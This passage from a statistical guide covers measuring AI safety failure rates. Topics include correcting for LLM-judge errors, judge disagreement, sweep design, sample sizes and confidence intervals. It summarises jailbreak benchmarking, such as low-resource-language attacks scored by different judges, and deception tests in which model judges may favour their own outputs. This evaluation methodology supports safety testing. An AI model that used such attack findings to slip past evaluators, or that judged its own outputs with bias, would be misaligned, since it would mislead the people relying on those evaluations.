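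The explanation is in the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mismatch. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

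Fiedler gets better results from PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. The estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose humans label a random 200 of the team's 1,000 responses under the first configuration and find 7.0% unsafe. The judge flagged 9.0% of those 200 but 8.0% of the full set, so the sample seems to contain slightly too many failures. With λ at 0.9, the method lowers the estimate to 7.0% − 0.9 × (9.0% − 8.0%) = 6.1%. It picks λ to minimise the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

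In the biology test, PPI++ put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. The direction was right, but the gap was three times too large, and the interval missed the true value. On mathematics questions, where the models were practically tied, PPI++ estimated a difference close to zero, while the shared correction again wrongly put one model ahead, even though the judge's *J* looked fairly similar for the two models. A team that can collect labels from every configuration should do so, and should make a weaker claim if *J* is low.

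### How the judge adds to the uncertainty

An interval around a corrected rate has to allow for the limited number of responses and for the limited number of human labels behind the sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give the variance. With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and *p* for the observed rate among *n* responses, it is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

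where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of human-labelled unsafe and safe responses. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. The formula treats the *n* responses as independent, which five responses to the same request are not, so the figures below are somewhat optimistic.

The team's 2.0% configuration has a corrected failure rate of 1.1%. The interval around that rate would be ±1.0 point if the judge's error rates were known exactly. If they are estimated from 100 unsafe and 100 safe labelled responses, the interval is ±2.4 points, and the data no longer rule out a rate of zero. Even an unlimited number of model responses would only narrow it to ±2.2 points because, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out, more automated judgments cannot remove the uncertainty in the human sample. Raising the number of labelled safe responses to 1,000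 narrows the interval from ±2.4 to ±1.2 points.

Almost all of the added uncertainty comes from the specificity, because nearly every response is safe and a small error in the false alarm rate applies to all the safe ones. For this configuration, the formula gives the least uncertainty with about 29 labelled safe responses for every unsafe one. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot of around ten responses of each kind, then using the rough error rates from the pilot to decide how to divide the remaining labels. They also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable when very few errors are observed.

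The gap between the two configurations is 6.7 points, with an interval of about ±2.2 points if both share one set of error rates, because an error in the false alarm rate then mostly cancels out. With separate sets of 100 and 100 labels, the interval is about ±3.7 points. The narrower interval is justified only if the judge has the same error rates on both configurations, and Fiedler recommends checking this by reporting the difference in *J* with its own interval. Even if that interval includes zero, the error rates may still differ, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

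### Different judges on the same responses

Three studies from 2026 changed the judge while keeping the responses fixed or nearly fixed. None had a full set of human labels, so they show how much the judges disagree but mostly can't establish which one is right.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, changed only the judge's instructions. She wrote 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. They varied in whether they asked the judge to assess each claim in a response separately or give a single overall verdict, and in whether they gave it an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied all 12 prompts to responses from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. This produced 28,812 judgments. Zhang excluded the 4.6% that her software couldn't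 read.

DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's prompt. Most of this 24.2-point range came from rewording, since three wordings of the same type of prompt differed by up to 20.1 points. Averaged over the six models, the full range was 13.4 points and the largest range within one type was 10.8. One set of wordings was generally harsher than the others. In the prompts with a persona, it differed mainly in calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator".

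Using the same prompt for every model does not solve the problem, because a harsher prompt doesn't raise all failure rates equally. GPT-4.1's failure rate varied by only 2.1 points across the 12 prompts. GLM-5 had a higher failure rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) but a lower one under another (15.0% against 16.8%). Large differences were more robust, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest failure rate under every prompt.

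The swing also depends heavily on the subject of the request. It was 39.6 points for copyright requests and no more than 5.4 for any other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they alone could shift the overall rate by about ten points. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful is a matter of opinion, and the judge's verdicts seem to change with the wording. A team testing requests about weapons would probably see much smaller swings than the headline figure. Zhang suggests reporting the range over several wordings, which is reasonable when there are no human labels, though the range doesn't show whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth.

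Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) changed the judge model in *ASSERT*. They tested for deception in conversation using ASSERT, a Microsoft tool that records every choice behind a safety audit in a written specification. A language model played the user in 120 scenarios of six turns each, and the judge checked each transcript against ten criteria. A transcript failed if it broke any criterion that applied to it. The paper reports the share of transcripts that complied, so the failure rates given here are 100% minus that share.

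On identical transcripts from GPT-5.5, the failure rate was 20% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 5% with Grok 4.3 (compliance of 80% and 95%). When Fogliato and colleagues ran one judge five times on the same transcripts, its rate stayed between 17% and 19%, and new conversations from the same scenarios gave 13% to 18%. Chance variation is therefore an unlikely explanation for a gap of 15 points. They then had all three models judge one another:

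| Model tested | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.7 | Judge: Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 3% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 33% | 3% |

The three judges do not agree on a ranking. GPT-5.5 is safest in the first column and least safe in the last. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each gave themselves the lowest failure rate, which looks like favouritism. Other researchers have found that model judges can prefer their own output. But each model may instead have learned a standard of honesty that its own answers meet, and the two explanations are hard to separate without human labels. The differences in the Grok column are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so that ranking deserves little weight.

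Two judges can report similar failure rates and still disagree on many transcripts. On the GPT-5.5 transcripts, the failure rates from the GPT-5.5 and Claude judges differ by only two percentage points, but the judges gave different labels to 26 of the 120 transcripts. At least one judge flagged 36 transcripts, and both flagged only 10. The Claude judge more often flagged mild concessions under pressure from the user, while the GPT-5.5 judge more often flagged plain factual errors. The failure rate also depended on how much evidence the judge required. It was about 20% when Fogliato and colleagues told the GPT-5.5 judge to flag any plausible sign of deception, and below 10% when they told it to flag only unambiguous cases.

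A long list of criteria can itself raise the failure rate. If a judge raises a false alarm on 1% of criteria, independently each time, then a transcript with ten applicable criteria and no real failures still has a 9.6% chance of being marked as a failure. The paper's margins of error cover only the sampling of transcripts, not judge error.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest disagreement. It compares three kinds of judge on eight attack methods, three small open models and 50 harmful requests. The first judge, keyword matching, counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is Qwen3-30B, a language model that scores responses against a written rubric for how specific and convincing they are.

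Attacks that use low-resource languages had a success rate of 96.0% (144 of 150) with keyword matching, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% (4 of 150) with the rubric judge. They ranked first of eight with keyword matching and last with the rubric judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses contain no refusal phrase and no harmful help, so the 96.0% is clearly wrong as a measure of harm.

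The 2.7% figure may still be wrong, because nobody checked the rubric judge against independent labels on these attacks. The classifier doesn't always count more failures than the rubric judge, since it gave another attack method a rate of zero where the rubric judge gave 37.3%. The three procedures also differed in how they chose among several responses to the same request, which accounts for an unknown part of the gap. A separate test with 100 responses to each unmodified request gives modest evidence in favour of the rubric. Keyword matching counted every request as a failure, while the rubric judge counted 50% and an informal manual review about 42%.

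Repeated attempts multiply false alarms, as a long list of criteria does. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, with independent errors, would count about 39.5% of requests as failures after 50 attempts each, even if the model never did anything unsafe. A judge that is accurate enough for a one-shot rate may therefore be far too inaccurate for an any-of-50 rate, so evaluators need to validate it on the rate they intend to report.

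### Labelling a sample and freezing the judge

The team can avoid most of these problems by having people label some responses from every configuration. Eiras and colleagues, cited by Zhang, found that small changes in the style of a model's output raised a judge's rate of missed failures by up to 24 points. Changing the system prompt can easily alter style that much, so a sample from one configuration is weak evidence about the judge's errors on another.

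The sample must include responses that the judge called safe, because those are where missed failures are found. Teams often review only the flagged responses, which reveals only false alarms. Suppose that under the first configuration the reviewers label all 80 flagged responses and a random 200 of the other 920. They confirm that 71 of the 80 are unsafe and find 2 unsafe responses among the 200. At that rate, the judge missed about 9 failures in the 920. The estimated total is then 80 unsafe responses, of which the judge caught 71, for a sensitivity of about 89%. The labelled responses alone would give 71 out of 73, or 97%, which is too high because the sample contains every flagged response but fewer than a quarter of the others.

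For all eight configurations, this takes 389 labels for the flagged responses and 1,600 for the rest. The 389 are well worth collecting because they remove every false alarm from the table. The 1,600 still leave considerable uncertainty. Finding 2 unsafe responses in 200 is compatible with 2 to about 30 missed failures in the 920. Under the 2.0% configuration, finding none in 200 would still allow for about 15 missed failures, more than the 10 or so that the judge caught. If the team can label more responses, it should label ones the judge called safe.

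Reviewers should not know which configuration a response came from. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the label for each response and recording who the reviewers were, what instructions they had and how they settled disagreements. The report should give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each configuration, with the counts used to calculate them, because a single agreement figure for the whole sweep can hide differences in the judge's errors between configurations.

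Published accuracy figures for a judge can't replace measuring its errors directly, because they rely on someone else's definition of failure. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model judges against human labels and then changed the safety policy in the judges' instructions. The judges mostly kept to the boundary between safe and unsafe that they had learned in training. Even a highly rated judge may therefore fail to apply a company's policy if that policy is unusually strict or permissive.

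Once the judge is good enough, the team should freeze its exact model version, prompt, temperature, score threshold and rule for reading verdicts for the whole sweep. If any of these has to change halfway through, the team should run the new judge on all the saved responses, including those already labelled.

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same answers even when its version is fixed. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran the same comparison three times, using a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 to judge two models' answers to 500 prompts. The overall score varied by about one point, but the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts between any two runs. These verdicts were preferences, often between answers of similar quality, and safety verdicts may well be steadier. Still, a team that plans to act on individual verdicts should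 run the judge at least twice. Agreement between the runs shows only that the judge is consistent, since it can make the same error each time.

Adding a second judge from a different developer is a further check that takes little extra work. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to Garak, a popular open-source tool that runs attacks on a model and reports success rates. Most of Garak's built-in judges are fixed rules. When a language model judged the same responses, it disagreed with Garak's judges on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The disagreement was 97% in one category and 1.3% in another, which showed where human attention was most needed.

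Erez and colleagues then used a third model as the reference and found that replacing the unreliable judges raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. They validated the reference model against human labels, which is essential because language models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. For the team's sweep, responses on which two judges disagree are good candidates for extra human review. These should be reviewed in addition to the random sample, since the disagreements will never include a response that both judges wrongly label safe.

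## Choosing which settings to vary and how many responses to collect

Once the judge is frozen, the team can choose which settings to vary in the sweep, which combinations to run, and how many responses to collect for each combination.

### Settings to vary and settings to fix

The team should first list the settings that will differ in real use. If half the company's customers turn reasoning on, a test with reasoning off doesn't measure how the model behaves for them. The team should then add the settings an adversary could choose. A customer who uses the model through an API can often set the temperature and write the system prompt, so testing only the company's defaults would miss configurations that an attacker could easily use.

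The team keeps every other setting fixed and records its value. *The Instability of Safety*, the temperature and seed study from the first section, is a good example. It lists the inference software and version, the type of graphics card, the batch size, and the limit of 512 tokens per response. The token limit can matter because it may cut off a response before the harmful part.

A small pilot can reveal broken values before the full sweep is run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested five wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until the software cut them off, so Messing dropped that wording. Keeping it and scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts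 from 2.7% to 70%.

A pilot can also show which settings are worth varying. Messing took 141 responses to requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and varied the judge model, its instructions and its temperature. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The judge's temperature contributed almost nothing. Messing projected that using three wordings of the instructions with three judges would cut the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) by 49%, but would take nine times as many judge calls as one wording with one judge. A full grid of five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would take 120 times as many calls and cut the standard error by only an extra 5%. The experiment used the same responses throughout, so it doesn't show whether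 the tested models' temperature matters.

The team also has to decide whether it wants to draw conclusions about only the values it tests or about a larger group they represent. The company is choosing between two system prompts, so results for those two are enough. To learn how the model behaves under the prompts that customers write, the team would need a random sample of those prompts. Two would be far too few, even if the team collected more responses under each.

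Every configuration should get the same requests. Some requests are much more likely to fail than others, so if two configurations get different sets, the difference between their failure rates partly reflects which requests each one got. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that using the same questions reduces the variance of a difference by 2Cov/*n*, where Cov is the covariance between the two sets of question-level averages and *n* is the number of questions. In Miller's example, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third without collecting more responses.

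### Four ways to lay out a sweep

The simplest layout changes one setting at a time. The team would run the old configuration (old prompt, temperature 1.0, reasoning off) and three others, each with a single change. In the invented table, the new prompt removes 10 failures per 1,000 responses, lowering the temperature removes 5, and turning reasoning on removes 50. Subtracting all three reductions from the old configuration's rate predicts 15 failures per 1,000, but the table shows 20 when all three changes are made together. The gap is small here, but this layout would miss even a large one because it never tests two changes together. It therefore can't detect interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on the value of another.

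The full grid runs all eight configurations and makes every interaction visible. It looks twice as expensive, but the cost depends mostly on the number of responses, and the grid uses them better. Suppose the team can afford 8,000 responses whichever layout it picks:

| Layout | Configurations | Responses behind each setting's effect | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4 | 2,000 against 2,000 | Invisible |
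| Half grid | 4 | 4,000 against 4,000 | Mixed with the effects of single settings |
| Full grid | 8 | 4,000 against 4,000 | Visible |
| Random sampling | As many as the team draws | About 4,000 against 4,000 | Only large ones |

In a grid, each response counts towards the comparisons between prompts, between temperatures, and between reasoning and no reasoning. Medical researchers use grids for the same reason. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial that needed 632 participants to test the components of a therapy together rather than in seven separate experiments.

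Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many responses as detecting a single effect of the same size. For example, to find out whether the new prompt helps less with reasoning on, the team has to compare the prompt's effect with reasoning on to its effect with reasoning off, and each of those estimates uses only half of the responses.

The half grid runs four of the eight configurations, chosen so that every pair of values from two settings appears exactly once. One such choice is new prompt, temperature 1.0, reasoning off; old prompt, 0.3, off; old prompt, 1.0, on; and new prompt, 0.3, on. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains the drawback of running only half the grid, which is that the effect of one setting can't be separated from the interaction of the other two. In the full invented grid, lowering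 the temperature removes an average of 5.25 failures per 1,000, but the half grid gives 2.5. The estimates differ because the new prompt removes fewer failures when reasoning is on, which in those four configurations looks the same as a weaker temperature effect.

*The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments* considers such fractions appropriate only if interactions are negligible compared with the effects of single settings. A safety team rarely knows in advance whether they are. It can separate the mixed effects later by running the other four configurations, as the textbook chapter *Generators and defining relationships* explains, but only if the provider hasn't changed the model in the meantime. Half grids also work better with more settings. With four two-valued settings, a half grid has eight configurations and, according to NIST, mixes the effects of single settings only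 with three-way interactions, which are usually small. Two-way interactions still mix with one another.

*Design of Experiments with Multiple Independent Variables* (Collins, Dziak and Li, 2009) treats the choice between complete and reduced grids as a question of resources. For language models, the half grid often saves very little. Four configurations with 2,000 responses each cost about as much to generate as eight with 1,000 each, and the estimates of single effects are no more precise. The half grid is worth considering when each configuration adds a fixed amount of work. In the previous section's plan, reviewers label 200 of the responses that the judge called safe from each configuration, so halving the number of configurations would save 800 labels. For three settings, the full grid is usually better. Changing one setting at a time is enough for someone who only wants to know what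 a single change would do to the current product.

A full grid becomes impractical when there are many settings, since ten two-valued settings have 1,024 combinations, and it can't cover every value of a continuous setting like temperature. In these cases, the team can draw each value at random from a stated range. This gives a good estimate of the average failure rate over that range and of any large effects of individual settings. With 59 random configurations, there is also a 95% chance that at least one is among the worst 5%. But if failures depend on one exact combination of all ten settings, 59 draws have only about a 6% chance of including it, and an adversary who can search for that combination may be more likely to find it.

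### Rerunning one configuration unchanged

Before interpreting differences between configurations, the team needs to know how much the failure rate varies between runs of the same configuration. The team can measure this variation, called the noise floor, by running one configuration again.

In the invented sweep, the first configuration had 80 failures in 1,000 responses. If they came from 16 requests that always fail, a rerun would give 80 again. If every request instead fails 8% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.9 percentage points for the rate from a single run and about 1.2 points for the difference between two runs. The new prompt's apparent reduction from 8.0% to 7.0%, in the first column of the table, would then be no larger than an ordinary difference between two runs of the same configuration.

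A single rerun can make a test look much steadier than it is. In the second case, two runs would land within half a point of each other about a third of the time by chance. Several reruns are better, and at least one should come at the end of the sweep, on a different day. The spread among the five responses to each request provides an estimate of the sampling noise. If the later rerun differs by much more than this noise would explain, something else has probably changed, such as the served model or the judge. Conversations have a noise floor too, as the repeated deception tests in the previous section showed.

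The rerun should use a high-temperature configuration, since one at temperature 0 would understate the noise for the others. The rerun uses the same 200 requests, so it doesn't measure how much the failure rate would change with a different set of 200.

### More requests or more responses per request

Let *N* be the number of requests and *R* the number of responses to each. The variance of the measured failure rate is

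*B*/*N* + *W*/(*N* × *R*),

where *B* is the variance of the failure probability between requests and *W* is the average variance within a request. For a request that fails with probability *p*, the variance within it is *p*(1 − *p*). The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Extra responses reduce only the second term, while extra requests reduce both.

Suppose a tenth of harmful requests fail 80% of the time under the first configuration and the rest never fail. The failure rate is then 8%, *B* is 0.0576 and *W* is 0.016.

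| Requests | Responses to each | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.7 points |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 1.7 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |

In this case, the team's 1,000 responses give only about as much information as 240 independent ones, and collecting ten times as many responses to the same 200 requests would hardly help. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic. For a fixed total number of responses, the variance is lowest with one response per prompt and as many prompts as possible. That derivation assumes that new prompts take no effort to produce, but good harmful requests take people time to write, so the best compromise is often two or three responses per request.

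If the team cares only about these 200 requests, the advice reverses, and collecting more responses per request is the only way to gain precision. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) treats the full benchmark as the target and shows that the between-item part of the variance shrinks to zero once the evaluator has run every item, leaving only *W*. In the example, the standard error is 0.4 points with 5 responses per request and 0.13 with 50. But the company will presumably also receive requests that are not on the list, and a precise estimate for these 200 doesn't cover those.

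Repeated responses have other uses. The any-of-*k* rate requires them, and without them the team can't estimate *B* and *W* separately.

The team could also collect more responses for some requests than for others. *Position* (2025) proposes a two-step procedure: query every question a few times, then divide the remaining budget in proportion to how much each question's results varied. A request that fails half the time would get about five times as many responses as one that fails 1% of the time. In a safety test, this procedure can miss rare failures. A request with no failures in the first step shows no variation, so it gets no further responses, even if it would fail once in fifty attempts. More complex adaptive methods can have a similar problem at small budgets. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the method in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*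 (2025) had sampled only 26% of the prompts after generating as many responses as there were prompts, and 76% after three times as many.

The total budget depends on the smallest difference that the team wants to detect. Miller gives the number of requests needed as

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/*δ*²,

where *δ* is the difference between the two true rates and *V* is the variance of the difference on a single request. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real difference of size *δ*. With one response per request and no correlation between the configurations, *V* is the sum of the two values of *p*(1 − *p*). To tell 2% from 1%, *V* is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295, and *n* is about 2,300.

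| True failure rates | Independent responses needed per configuration |
|---|---|
| 8% and 2% | About 200 |
| 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |
| 8% and 7% | About 10,900 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | About 23,500 |

The team's sweep is therefore large enough to confirm that the first and last configurations differ, but far too small to show reliably that the new prompt alone reduces failures from 8% to 7%. Averaging over a grid of settings makes small differences easier to detect, as does testing both configurations on the same requests. Using the same requests can reduce the number needed to tell 2% from 1% from 2,300 to about 780 in the best case, where 1% of requests always fail under both configurations and another 1% always fail under only one.

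Ordinary capability tests have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, warns that a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand items. Miller considers a hypothetical test with 198 questions, almost the same size as the team's. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to about 6.6.

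Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that lower temperature. Suppose the answer is one word and the failure probabilities at temperature 1.0 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. At temperature 0, each request either always fails or never does, so *W* falls to 0 but *B* triples to 1/4. The total for a single response is 1/4 in both cases, but at temperature 0 collecting repeated responses can't reduce any of it. The average failure rate can also change. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 instead, it rises from 67% to 75%.

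### Changing labels and steady rates

How large *W* is for real safety tests is an empirical matter, and two studies seem to disagree about it.

Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (December 2025, revised October 2026) collected five responses at each of four temperatures for 876 harmful requests from two standard sets. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and a request "flipped" if its responses did not all get the same label.

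| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

A single differing label counts as a flip, so the flip rate rises with the number of responses, as an any-of-*k* rate does. This is partly why the last column is higher. Many flips also involve partial compliance. With only two labels, the average flip rate across all 20 responses falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counts as safe. Flips are also concentrated in some topics. Among the requests that Larsen classified as copyright-related, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, while none of the requests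 about self-harm were unstable.

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested 56 models on 440 unsafe requests, mostly collecting one response per request at temperature 0.7. To check whether chance mattered, they ran 26 of the open models three times and concluded that the overall failure rates did not vary significantly. They also reran six models at temperature 0, which changed the rates by −3 to +5 points. Other settings had much larger effects. A system prompt that stressed safety lowered the rates of five models by 8 to 16 points, and formatting the requests incorrectly raised the rate of Llama 2 7B from 14% to 44%. Newer models may behave differently.

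Both results can be true because they measure different things. Larsen counted the requests whose label ever changed, while Xie and colleagues averaged over all requests, where changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. Suppose a quarter of the 440 requests had a 50% chance of failing in each run and the rest never changed. About half of those 110 requests would fail in each run, though not the same ones, and the overall failure rate would have a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. Vicuna 7B's 5-point rise at temperature 0 is about four times that, so temperature probably had some effect on this model. In Larsen's data, full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, where the labels were least stable overall, though Larsen suspects that the models wrote less coherent answers there.

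The two studies therefore support collecting different numbers of responses. Larsen recommends at least three per request. At temperature 1.0, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five responses for 90.3% of requests, and the majority label of three responses matched it for 94.8%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples are part of the five they are compared with. The recommendation suits a team that wants a verdict on each request, perhaps to decide which ones to fix. For estimating the overall failure rate, it is better to collect one response to each of three times as many requests. A noise floor of one percentage point is also a problem for models that rarely fail, because it could hide the difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%.

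Some of the flips came from the judge rather than the tested model. Larsen checked this by finding requests for which all five responses at temperature 0 were identical, character for character. The judge gave mixed labels on one of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and nine of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 are judge noise. If the judge were equally inconsistent on Qwen's other responses, it would produce about 51 flips by itself, though nine cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two flips out of about 45, so most of its flips at temperature 0 probably reflect real changes in the text. Larsen attributes such changes to tiny rounding differences when the graphics card processes many requests together.

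A team can run this check on its own sweep by having the judge label a few hundred saved responses a second time. If the labels change nearly as often as they do between fresh responses, collecting more responses from the model is a poor use of the budget.

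## Uncertainty in one rate and in the difference between two rates

Suppose a tester collects 100 responses, each to a different request, and finds 2 failures. The measured failure rate is 2%, but another 100 responses could easily have contained none or five. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the result. The method used to calculate it should give a range that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

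The textbook interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* independent responses is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Miller, whose paper is the usual starting point for statistics on language model tests, recommends intervals of this kind. For 2 failures in 100 responses, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The lower limit is negative for any test with one, two or three failures in more than about a dozen responses. With no failures, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the test has ruled out any chance of failure.

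### Intervals when failures are few

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In *Position*, a reply to Miller, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova advise against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated 80,000 small tests with known true rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 data points, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

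The true rates were drawn evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the formula look more accurate than it would be in safety tests, where failure rates are often close to zero. If the true rate is 2%, a test of 100 responses finds no failures 13% of the time, and the interval then has zero width and excludes the true rate. The interval's actual coverage is about 87%.

The textbook formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so a test that happens to find too few failures also makes the interval too narrow. Wilson's interval, from 1927, instead considers every possible true rate and keeps those for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that belongs to that true rate. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

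[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96. For 2 failures in 100, the interval is 0.6% to 7.0%. It isn't centred on 2%, because a rate can be much further above 2% than below it.

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is the true rate at which 2 or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 2 or fewer would. This gives 0.2% to 7.0%. The exact interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is wider than necessary. When the true rate is 2% and *n* is 100, it contains the true rate 98.5% of the time, compared with 94.9% for Wilson's interval.

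Wilson's interval is the better default for tables and plots. The exact interval suits a claim that needs a guarantee, such as "the failure rate is below our release threshold". When failures are extremely rare, a 95% Wilson interval can contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time. With 1,000 responses and a true rate just under 0.018%, it does so only 84% of the time. The misses occur in tests that find a failure, where the interval overstates the failure rate. In a safety test, that is less dangerous than understating it.

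Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a simple Bayesian interval, calculated by treating all true rates as equally likely and then updating on the data. After 2 failures in 100, the updated distribution is Beta(3, 99), and its central 95% is again 0.6% to 7.0%. The choice between this interval and Wilson's rarely matters.

Miller and Bowyer disagree less than the title of the reply suggests, because Bowyer and colleagues accept the textbook method for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and several of Miller's examples are that large. For failure rates, though, the number of failures matters more than the number of responses. With 3 failures in 10,000 responses, the textbook interval still extends below zero.

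### What zero failures can show

If the true failure rate is θ, the chance of finding no failures in *n* independent responses is (1 − θ)^*n*. The largest rate that still fits a clean result is the one at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − θ)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × log(1 − θ) = −3.0, and because log(1 − θ) is very close to −θ for small rates,

θ ≈ 3/*n*.

With no failures in 200 responses, the rule of three gives an upper 95% limit of about 1.5% on the true failure rate. This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the high side. The two-sided exact interval allows only a 2.5% risk on that side, so it runs from 0% to 1.8%.

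If the judge catches only 90% of failures, the 1.5% limit applies to the failures it can catch, and the limit on the true rate is about 1.7%.

Kaur (2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and uses the same reasoning in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to work out what a test with no failures can show. If the true failure rate is 1%, a tester needs 298 independent prompts to have at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough.

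Kaur also compares two possible failure rates, one half the other. When the higher rate is 1%, 138 prompts without a failure double the odds in favour of the lower rate, and 457 multiply them by ten. When the higher rate is 0.1%, even 520 prompts without a failure multiply the odds by only 1.3. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't double the odds. Kaur concludes that other kinds of evidence have to support claims about harms that rare.

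These calculations assume independent results. If the team finds no failures in 1,000 responses, five to each of 200 requests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. But if each request either always fails or never does, the test contains only 200 independent results, and the limit is 1.5%. The team can't tell from the data which case applies, because estimating how failures cluster requires some failures. The cautious choice is 1.5%, at least for a claim about requests outside the test set.

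### Five responses to one request

Under the last configuration in the invented sweep, the team found 20 failures in 1,000 responses, which gives a Wilson interval of 1.3% to 3.1%. However, the five responses to each request resemble each other. If the first is unsafe, the second is much more likely to be unsafe too, so it adds less information than a response to a new request would.

The within-request correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. In the notation of the previous section it equals *B*/(*B* + *W*), the share of the total variance that lies between requests. It is 0 if every request has the same failure probability and 1 if each request always fails or never does. With *m* responses to each request, the variance of the failure rate is larger than it would be with independent responses by a factor called the design effect,

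1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

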